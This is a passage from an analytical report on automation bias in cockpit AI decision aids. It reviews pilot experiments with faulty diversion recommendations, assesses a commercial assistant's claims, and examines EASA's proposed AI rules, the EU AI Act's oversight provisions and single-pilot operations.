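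Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer could warn about any route too close to a developing storm, or withhold it. This safeguard would not depend on the pilot noticing the danger, although it too would require designers to anticipate the problem.

### Explanations and confidence figures

The associations also want pilots to see how an AI system arrived at its options and how confident it is. A review of earlier research by Zhang and colleagues reports mixed results for explanations. Explanations often increase blind trust, even among experts in the task, although an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that they can reduce overreliance under certain conditions. An experiment by Dorneich and colleagues also found that giving pilots an aid's reasons increased their trust in it when its information was poor.

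Confidence figures have worked better. Several studies found that they helped people decide when to rely on a system, but only if well calibrated, so that answers with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. Calibration is often hard to achieve, and a model can be wrong with high confidence. Most research on AI recommendations has tested members of the public on simple, artificial tasks, so it is weaker evidence about pilots than the diversion experiment.

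A confidence figure would probably not have helped with Hanover. The aid's table did not include traffic, so a figure calculated from it would not have accounted for traffic, and the pilot would have seen high confidence in an incomplete calculation.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the system counted, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, while only three asked why it gave a particular recommendation. These questions suggest that stating what a figure includes would be a more practical kind of transparency than explaining a model's reasoning, and it is easier to do. But the researchers had already warned the pilots in general terms that the AI ignored anything outside the table, and most of those with recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A specific note beside Hanover, such as "traffic not considered", might work better.

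Letting pilots edit the criteria had mixed effects. Some pilots were surprised that the aid did not recommend their preferred airport, so they relaxed or removed criteria that they considered unimportant. If the airport then appeared among the recommendations, they took this as confirmation, even though they had changed the calculation to get that result. One pilot could not get the aid to recommend his choice, and this led him to reconsider the decision.

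Designers can also withhold the recommendation until the person has made an initial decision. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which measures like this reduced overreliance, but they note that these measures make a system less pleasant to use. Some pilots in the diversion study proposed the same approach, and one compared it to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer will give an honest opinion.

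This would make the pilot's judgement more independent of the aid but leave the pilot without advice during the first and possibly busiest part of the decision. That may be acceptable when a destination closes an hour before landing, but it is harder to justify when there is smoke in the cockpit.

### Newer assistants

Several European projects are developing assistants for the same kinds of decision. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (Dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant from the HAIKU project that helps pilots change their route. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024) compares three forms of assistance with rerouting and diversions: decision support, cooperative assistance and collaborative assistance. The pilot tells the assistant the main goal, such as passenger comfort or profitability, and the assistant looks for a suitable solution.

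Stating a goal is quicker than drawing a route, and it keeps the pilot in charge of priorities. But a reasonable goal can lead to a poor plan. On the flight from Cheyenne, a pilot who asked the 1990s software for the smoothest possible flight got the route between the storms. A more capable assistant would need to recognise when a goal conflicts with safety and tell the pilot.

*Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) describes the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing to help pilots choose an airport in an emergency. According to DLR's *IPAS assistance system supports pilots in the cockpit*, its AI analyses large amounts of information and prepares it for the decision. This is close to what most pilots in the diversion experiment valued.

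DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports the European project DARWIN's first crewed test flights of another assistant, a "digital co-pilot" meant to reduce pilots' workload. The partners tested it in simulated emergencies during several flights. Such trials can show whether an assistant functions in a real aircraft and whether pilots can work with it. To measure how well pilots catch its mistakes, researchers also have to make it give faulty advice, as they did with Hanover.

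Language models may be the next source of route and diversion advice. Airbus signed an agreement in May 2026 with the French language-model developer Mistral AI, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists pilot assistance among the intended uses. A pilot could ask a language model what its advice left out or what would change it, which pilots could not do with the aids in the two experiments. The answer would help only if it were more complete than the original recommendation. A model that did not account for traffic might give a fluent list of other uncertainties and leave the pilot more reassured.

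In both experiments with older software, pilots accepted a plan that was weak because of information the computer had not used. This can happen with any system that gives a finished answer, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned from data. The proportions of pilots who were misled, four in ten and six in eight, are not reliable estimates for AI systems, because each comes from a small group and a single faulty plan.

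### FOR-DEC AI: a product and its claims

In September 2026, Kairos Aeroespacial presented a cockpit assistant called FOR-DEC AI at an EASA conference in Cologne. It is named after a decision-making method that many airlines teach. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and the hyphen represents a pause for thought before the decision.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company told prospective users that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and says the crew will be able to trace the system's reasoning. As described, this is close to what the pilots' associations want.

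Kairos Aeroespacial makes larger claims in an undated investor flyer, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*. The flyer promises "better, faster, and safer decisions under stress" and describes the system guiding a captain through each step within seconds when there is smoke in the cockpit. It also calls the product the world's first AI-assisted, structured decision-support system for the cockpit. The two earlier experiments make that claim look doubtful, at least if "AI-assisted" covers software like theirs. NASA had also published a report on a diversion aid called Diverter in 1990.

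As evidence, the company says in its flyer that it developed the system with universities and validated it in an Airbus A350 simulator. It does not say how many pilots took part, what they did, what it measured or how the results compared with those of crews without the system. It also does not mention a test with faulty advice. The company uses the flyer to seek money for certification too, so its statement that the product is "fully aligned" with EASA's plans for AI is its own assessment and not an approval.

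The system's appearance at the conference adds little to this evidence. It was one of ten finalists in EASA's first "AI Olympics". EASA accepted the first 50 entries submitted by questionnaire, and developers could enter either a concept or a product. Ryan reports that the conference audience voted for the winners. A place in the final shows that the idea interested EASA, not that the system is safe or that pilots make better decisions with it.

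The case for the product is plausible. Pilots in the diversion experiment said that the table of airports saved them from filling in a similar one by hand, and that collecting the facts can take too long in an emergency. Software that collected the facts reliably would leave more time for judgement.

But while collecting the facts, a pilot may also notice that one is missing. If the software supplies the facts, options and risks, the pilot uses the pause before the decision to review the software's work. In the Cheyenne case, pilots checked the computer's route against the computer's own forecast and missed the route's main weakness.

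The company could test this in its A350 simulator by having some crews use the FOR-DEC method by hand and others use the software. In one emergency the software would have all the information it needed, and in another it would lack a fact that an experienced crew could think of, such as traffic at the recommended airport. The test would have to compare the quality of decisions as well as their speed, because the software may save time by leading crews to skip an important question.

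## Europe's proposed rules on AI and the human role

Kairos Aeroespacial advertises its assistant as aligned with EASA's plans for AI, which are still proposals. The proposals go beyond giving the pilot the final decision. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and called for a workable human role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover. Such rules could prevent some of the failures seen in the experiments, depending on how EASA writes and tests them.

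### Where the proposals stand

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI that assists or works with people in any part of aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will adapt these to particular fields, such as flight operations. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet answered them or published the second proposal when Ryan reported on the work on 10 September 2026.

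EASA's first proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that go on learning in service, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots. EASA described similar limits in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the training industry. Developers could still retrain a model on the ground and release it as a controlled update. The ban on learning in service should help pilots, because knowing an aid's weaknesses is of little use if they change from one flight to the next.

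The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, from June 2026, adds more AI techniques and covers "advanced automation". EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The proposal also covers large language models, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of its opening chapters.

A concept paper is not binding, but EASA can apply its ideas to aircraft before any general rule exists. It can impose a special condition on a design when existing certification specifications do not cover a new technology. EASA wrote a special condition for machine learning in April 2022, and the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has included it in a consultation. The special condition arranges EASA's guidance under four headings, one of which is explainability. The 2026 draft also has four headings, but one is now human-centred design, which covers the whole of how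 people and AI work together.

### Who decides at each level

EASA sorts AI into levels by how much authority the human hands over. The table combines EASA's descriptions with the unofficial summary's account of the sublevels. The last column is an illustration of what an aid for choosing a diversion airport might do at each level.

| Level | Who decides | A diversion aid at this level |
|---|---|---|
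| 0: background information | Human; the AI has no direct user | Processes weather data for other systems |
| 1A: augmentation | Human | Highlights weather and runway problems at nearby airports |
| 1B: support for decisions | Human | Ranks the airports and recommends one |
| 2A: cooperation | AI takes some decisions towards the human's goal; human can override at any time | Plans and flies the route to an airport the pilot has chosen |
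| 2B: collaboration | Human and AI share a goal and divide the work; human can override at any time | Works out the diversion with the pilot and takes over tasks as the workload changes |
| 3A: advanced automation | AI; a human at a distance can step in when alerted | Diverts by itself while someone on the ground is on call |
| 3B: advanced automation | AI, with no human involved | Diverts by itself |

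The levels measure formal authority, not influence. In the diversion experiment, most pilots who received only recommendations accepted the faulty recommendation of Hanover. Their aid would count as Level 1B because they were free to choose another airport. It would still be Level 1B if every pilot followed every recommendation, although it would then affect the flight in much the same way as a system that chose the airport itself.

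EASA partly corrects for this. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA wrote that the effort developers put into assurance should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". Under this principle, a recommendation that crews nearly always accept would need stronger evidence, even if the pilot formally makes the decision. To apply it, EASA would have to know how crews use an aid in practice, which it can't learn from a description of the aid's functions.

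The European Cockpit Association wants a stricter limit. In Halldale's article, it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. This objection applies to all of Level 2. Ordinary autopilots already have limited authority, so the association needs a reason to treat AI differently. Its complaint about "black box" systems provides a reasonable one, because engineers can list an autopilot's rules but not those of a learned system.

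The dispute may not matter in practice for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects to approve Level 3B systems in 2050. Crews are therefore likely to encounter AI first as advice they can reject, which is also the form that the experiments on commission errors tested.

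### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it automatically or too much. The article calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

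Learning about automation bias reduced commission errors among Skitka's students but not omission errors, so awareness is only a modest remedy. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. It generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second person for other kinds of AI.

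Article 14 of the *EU AI Act* also does not apply directly to airliners, because the Act leaves civil aviation to its own certification system. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that, when the European Commission adopts rules on AI safety components, the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". EASA prepares such rules, and NPA 2025-07 is its response to those requirements. This wording leaves EASA more freedom than a duty to copy Article 14 would.

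Article 108 at first covered only some of the Commission's powers over aviation, including those over airworthiness. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, the first of which is Article 27, on pilots and cabin crew. The extension is useful because a pilot's ability to oversee AI depends on training as well as equipment.

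The same amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules. For AI built into regulated products, they will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). They will not by themselves create new requirements for cockpits, because those have to come through aviation rules.

Cooley also reports a narrower definition of "safety component", under which AI functions that only assist users will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. If the developer of a diversion aid argues that its product qualifies for this exception because a pilot checks every recommendation, the Hanover result is a good reason to reject that argument.

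### The Hanover aid under the proposed rules

The diversion aid recommended Hanover because it did not account for traffic, and a learned system could have the same gap. A developer might seek EASA's approval for such a system as a Level 1B aid.

According to EASA's comments to Halldale, the developer would have to define the conditions in which the aid will operate and show that its training and test data represent them. This requirement comes closest to addressing the cause of the fault. If the conditions included the sudden closure of a large airport, a test on past closures could show that the aid sends too many aircraft to the same place. But someone has to think of including closures, so it would help developers to ask pilots which situations to test.

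EASA's draft would also require the developer to provide explanations, of which *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* distinguishes two kinds. Operational explanations give the pilot the right amount of information at the right moment, while development explanations give engineers and investigators much more detail. For Hanover, the aid might truthfully explain that the weather was good and the flight short. This could make the wrong airport more convincing, which would be consistent with the experiment by Dorneich and colleagues.

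EASA told Halldale that explanations and human-centred design should help users understand a system's limitations and step in safely. A note of what the aid had left out would help them do this better than a list of reasons. The deeper explanations are mainly useful after an accident. Together with the traceable records EASA also wants, they could save investigators from having to reconstruct what a system displayed, as the BEA had to do for the flight director bars on Air France 447.

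Alerts would help when an aid meets conditions outside those its developer defined, such as the combination of failures on Qantas 32, and EASA's proposal addresses such cases. At Hamburg, though, the weather, fuel and runway data could all have been normal. A monitor for unusual inputs would have detected nothing, because the problem was an input the aid never received.

The right to override would not have changed the outcome either, since the pilots already had it. That right matters more at Level 2, where the AI acts. In an example from the previous version of the Concept Paper, described by Inside Unmanned Systems, the crew monitors a system and can override or disconnect it at any time. The 737 MAX crews could do the same with MCAS, so a useful rule would require developers to test whether crews can use the override in practice.

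Training could reduce the number of pilots who accept Hanover, particularly if they practise with faulty recommendations. The researchers' general warning to participants was not enough.

The proposal's specification on human-centred design deals most directly with over-reliance. According to 120magl, its aims include shared awareness of the situation, flexible division of tasks and error management. A developer could meet the error-management aim by asking the pilot to choose an airport before the aid shows its own choice, when there is time. EASA recognises that people can trust AI too little as well as too much. A design that only made pilots suspicious would also lead them to reject good advice, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen.

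Some of the language in this debate, such as a rule that the pilot "remains the decision-maker", only restates who is responsible for the decision, which the law on the pilot in command already settles. It gives the pilot no new way to find the error. Every participant who chose Hanover and every pilot who shut down a healthy engine in the 1998 experiment was already the decision-maker.

### How much credit the human check should get

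The proposal bases the depth of testing on how much harm a failure could do. 120magl describes five hazard classes, from deaths to no effect, and assurance levels that rise with the risk. For an advisory system, the harm depends partly on what the pilot does with the advice, so a developer who assumes a vigilant pilot can classify a risky aid as safe.

The share of dangerous recommendations that pilots are assumed to catch can greatly affect the estimated risk. Suppose an aid gives a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 uses, and its developer assumes that pilots will catch 99 per cent of these. One use in 100,000 would then lead to a dangerous decision. If pilots caught only a quarter, like the group that received recommendations in the Hamburg scenario, 75 uses in 100,000 would lead to one. Eight pilots and one scenario are too few to set a catch rate for certification, but the developer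 would need some evidence for the 99 per cent.

Boeing made this kind of assumption when it expected pilots to recognise and stop an MCAS failure. EASA now suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations", which may be the most useful question in its paper. Answering it properly would require tests in which the aid fails when the crew doesn't expect it.

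EASA proposes a related rule for AI tools that approved organisations use, for instance in design or maintenance. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal proof that it is fit for its purpose. Few cockpit checks would meet that standard. For example, the pilots' check on the simulated flight from Cheyenne was not independent, because they checked the computer's route against the same weather forecast the computer had used.

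The draft Concept Paper also includes an idea called net safety benefit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and one of its boards would judge each case. The idea is sensible, since conventional certification gives a manufacturer little credit for accidents its product prevents.

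But any estimate of the benefit would have to account for the mistakes that the aid causes pilots to make. A developer who counted the stalls that accurate information prevented in the icing experiment, but not those that inaccurate information added, would greatly overstate the benefit. Lower assurance could also let more faults through, which would reduce the benefit used to justify the lower assurance.

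### Level 3: who watches when nobody is there

EASA says that at Level 3 the human may be "remotely present, or not present during the operation". According to the unofficial summary, the draft has two substitutes for continuous supervision. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in place of a person.

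Remote oversight creates the conditions for omission errors. The students in Skitka's study made many such errors even with accurate gauges in view, and a supervisor who waits for an alert might have no reason to look at any gauges. The supervisor can help with problems the system recognises but can do little about those it misses, so the safety of the flight depends on how often the system misses serious problems.

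Delegated oversight avoids this weakness if the second system can detect faults that the first cannot. The second system would need independent data as well as independent software, because two programs that lack traffic information would both choose Hanover. The summary presents both forms of oversight as ways to satisfy Article 14. That is doubtful for delegated oversight, because the article requires that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee the system. EASA may be able to allow it only because aviation rules must take the article into account but need not apply it word for word.

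Removing the human from a decision can still be right, as it was when Auto GCAS saved an unconscious fighter pilot. But Auto GCAS has one narrow task, and a system that manages a whole flight would face many more situations in which the right action is unclear. EASA still lists responsibility for such a system's decisions as an open question.

### What aviation professionals think

EASA (2025) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint of 4. About two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight. Respondents worried about accountability, safety and the limits of AI performance, and feared that people would lose skills if AI took over their tasks. A strong majority wanted EASA and national authorities to regulate and supervise AI.

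Most respondents may have accepted most of the scenarios, even though two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight. If each respondent had a 13 per cent chance of rejecting any given scenario, independently of their other answers, about two-thirds would reject at least one. The average rejection rate was probably higher than 13 per cent, because a person who dislikes one use of AI will tend to dislike others.

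EASA has also prepared a survey of the general public. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), it would ask how far people accept AI that makes recommendations or even decisions, and whether human operators must be able to intervene at any time. EASA could learn from the answers what passengers will tolerate, but not whether intervention would work. People who find a human override reassuring may accept a system whose override is of little use.

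The concern about lost skills relates more directly to safety. A pilot who no longer practises choosing routes or diversion airports will be worse at judging the AI's recommendations. If AI also becomes more reliable, the pilot will see fewer faults to learn from. Recurrent training without the AI would be one remedy, which would suit both EASA's emphasis on training and the pilots' associations' wish to preserve human judgement.

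### One pilot at the controls

The value of the human check also depends on how many pilots are on duty. Airbus has worked with Cathay Pacific on letting one pilot fly an A350 during cruise while the other rests, and Dassault has pursued a similar idea for its Falcon 10X business jet. EASA calls these extended minimum-crew operations. Supporters argue that cruise is usually quiet, that modern automation can handle more emergencies, and that long flights could carry fewer pilots while still giving them proper rest.

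In June 2025, EASA concluded from a study it had commissioned that, with current cockpits, flights with one pilot at the controls could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two. The study's concerns included a lone pilot becoming incapacitated, fatigue, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, and the loss of cross-checking. The finding does not establish how many more accidents such flights would have, and a better cockpit could lead to a different conclusion.

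Pilots' unions oppose the idea in principle. The European Cockpit Association campaigns against it under the slogan "One Means None", and the unions argue that airlines want it mainly to save money. Airlines' motives don't determine whether the idea is safe, and the unions have their own interest in protecting pilots' jobs. But the manufacturers want to change an arrangement with a very good safety record, so it is reasonable to ask them to prove that the change is safe.

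The experiments give the unions moderate support. A second person helped professional pilots notice unreliable airspeed, but did not help Skitka's students catch wrong directives. On real flights, an extra pilot was often free to investigate while somebody else flew. A lone pilot with an AI adviser would have to fly, deal with the failure and check the advice. The resting colleague might need several minutes to understand the situation.

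AI could do some of a second pilot's work, such as reading checklists or noticing a wrong setting, but it would be a poor replacement for the second pilot's check on the AI itself. If the same system recommended an airport and then confirmed the choice, the confirmation would add almost no assurance. A manufacturer that cited AI as a reason to remove a pilot should therefore have to show that the remaining pilot catches the AI's faults about as often as two pilots would.

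### The American approach

The United States has no aviation counterpart to NPA 2025-07. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance starts with the evidence needed for particular uses and leaves broader standards until later. EASA, by contrast, is writing a general framework first and adapting it to each field afterwards.

The American case-by-case method fits the argument of Kaliardos, the FAA specialist, that levels of automation hide important details. A single aid may display weather, recommend an airport and load the route, and each function can mislead a pilot differently. Under EASA's general framework, developers learn earlier what they will have to prove. The framework also covers over-reliance for every AI system, whereas a case-by-case regulator could overlook it in an aid that seems harmless.

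The FAA's roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person and says that responsibility must stay with humans, whereas EASA's Level 2B describes human and AI as a team with a shared goal. The difference is partly in wording, but calling software a teammate could encourage pilots to give its advice the weight of a colleague's opinion. A human first officer may know relevant facts that nobody entered in the software's tables, such as the traffic at Hanover.

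Both regulators can already demand some protection against pilot error. Their certification rules for large aircraft require cockpit equipment to help crews manage, as far as practicable, the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make with it. Given the simulator experiments, accepting a plausible but faulty recommendation is clearly one of those mistakes. American airline rules also require at least two pilots, so for now an AI adviser there would supplement a full crew.
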